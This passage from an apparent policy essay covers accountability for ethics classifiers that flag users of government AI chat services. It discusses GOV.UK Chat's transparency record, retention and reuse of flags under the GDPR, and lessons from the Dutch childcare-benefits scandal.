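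Even a published record may leave out what a flagged user wants to know. GDS states in its record for GOV.UK Chat, under "Appeals and review", that the tool neither makes nor assists decisions. Under "Human review", it describes users checking the answers against the linked pages. Both entries fit the tool's summaries of official guidance, but the record also mentions an administrative system that highlights malicious use, and restricting a user on that basis would be a decision about a person. GDS lists precision and recall among its measures but gives no results. The record describes a four-week test with at most 2,000 users, and its update log shows no revision since October 2025.

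For an ethics classifier, a useful record would contain:

- the labels in plain language, and the actions each can trigger;
- false-positive rates on the service's own traffic, for each language;
- the number of flags, restrictions, appeals and successful appeals in each quarter;
- the organisations that receive flags, and how long the office keeps them;
- the model version and the official responsible for the thresholds.

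The office could give auditors the exact thresholds without publishing them. *From Prediction to Public Accountability* recommends also keeping evidence of the alternatives considered, because a threshold turns a score into a burden on people. In the running example, this evidence could show how many more harmless messages the office agreed to flag when it chose a lower threshold.

The EU has its own public database, where a provider that uses the exemption for narrow tasks still has to register its system, although the EU shortened the form in 2026. A classifier outside the high-risk categories doesn't have to be registered, and most ethics classifiers probably fall outside them. A public body that publishes only when the law requires it may therefore never publish anything about its classifier.

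### How long to keep flags, and who else may use them

At 240 flags a day, the running example produces 87,600 flags a year, of which 58,400 are wrong. If nobody reviewed the flags and the office kept them for 12 months, as GDS does with questions and answers, it would hold tens of thousands of false records about people. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, personal data must be accurate, and an office may keep it in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose of processing it requires.

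The right period depends on what happened to the flag. The periods below are suggestions.

| Record | What to keep | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Flag that nobody reviewed | The flag and the text | A few weeks, then only the totals |
| Flag that an official overturned | The text without the user's identity, for testing | Until the test set no longer needs it |
| Upheld flag that counts towards a block | The flag, the text and the reason | For a fixed period such as six months |
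| Flag behind a block or a report | The full record | Until the time for appeals and court action is over |

Deleting too early can harm the user as well. If the office erased the conversation after 30 days, a claimant who complained to the ombudsman after 60 could no longer show that she had been quoting a letter.

Reusing flags is riskier than storing them for a long time, because a flag may mean something different to the next reader. Suppose a fraud team asks for the names of everybody flagged for disinformation. The classifier only estimated whether a text resembled disinformation. Nobody tested it for fraud, so its error rate for fraud is unknown. A flag that only put a conversation in a review queue would now influence who gets investigated.

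Article 5 also requires an office to collect data for specified purposes and not to use it in ways incompatible with them. An office that told users it only checked conversations for safety would therefore find it hard to justify passing flags on for fraud detection. Britain has loosened this principle, and Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* reports that organisations there now have much more freedom to reuse personal data for training and developing AI. Training a better classifier on old conversations is less dangerous for the people who wrote them than a fraud investigation, and an office should approve the two separately. GDS lists no data-sharing agreements for GOV.UK Chat.

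If an office shares a flag, it should also send the text, the label's definition, the official's decision and the classifier's precision. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, it must tell recipients about later corrections unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Without a list of recipients, the office can't do this, and an overturned flag would stay in another agency's files.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits case

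Risk flags can do serious damage when nobody reviews them effectively, as happened in the Netherlands. From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a model that scored childcare benefit applications for risk and sent the riskiest to officials for a manual check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. According to Amnesty International's 2021 account, the officials received no information about why an application had a high score.

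Under the strict reading of Dutch law at the time, a parent who couldn't prove a small part of their childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros in total. The tax administration refused normal payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. The highest administrative court supported the strict reading until October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

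The tax administration also kept a list of suspected fraudsters, which eventually covered about 270,000 people. Many of them didn't know about it, so they couldn't challenge their entries. In 2022, the Dutch data-protection authority fined the tax administration €3.7 million after finding that the list had no legal basis, contained incorrect information and held people's data for too long.

In *AllotNet*, a model for distributing humanitarian aid, Nowak (2026) proposes the rule that software may put people in a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". The Dutch risk model followed that rule, since officials made the decisions. Families were still harmed because officials couldn't see why they were checking a given family, the penalties were out of proportion to the errors, and parents couldn't find out what they had done wrong.

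An ethics classifier scores messages, whereas the Dutch model scored applications for benefits. A high score in the Dutch system went straight to someone who could stop a payment, while a wrong flag from an ethics classifier usually leads to a delayed answer or a review the user never hears about. The evidence is also simpler. A flagged user can read the sentence that triggered the flag and explain it, but Dutch parents could not dispute a score built from many facts about them. Much of the Dutch harm came from benefits law and the courts, so a better model alone would not have prevented it.

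Some of these differences disappear once flags leave the assistant. A caseworker who finds "disinformation" in a claimant's file, without the flagged message or a reason, knows as little as the Dutch officials did. Unequal treatment can also arise without nationality as an input, for example if the classifier wrongly flags people who write in a second language more often than others. The simplest protection is to keep flags in a system that caseworkers can't open. An official who believes a caseworker needs to know about a message should have to send the message itself, with a written reason. The user should get a copy unless that would endanger somebody or an investigation.
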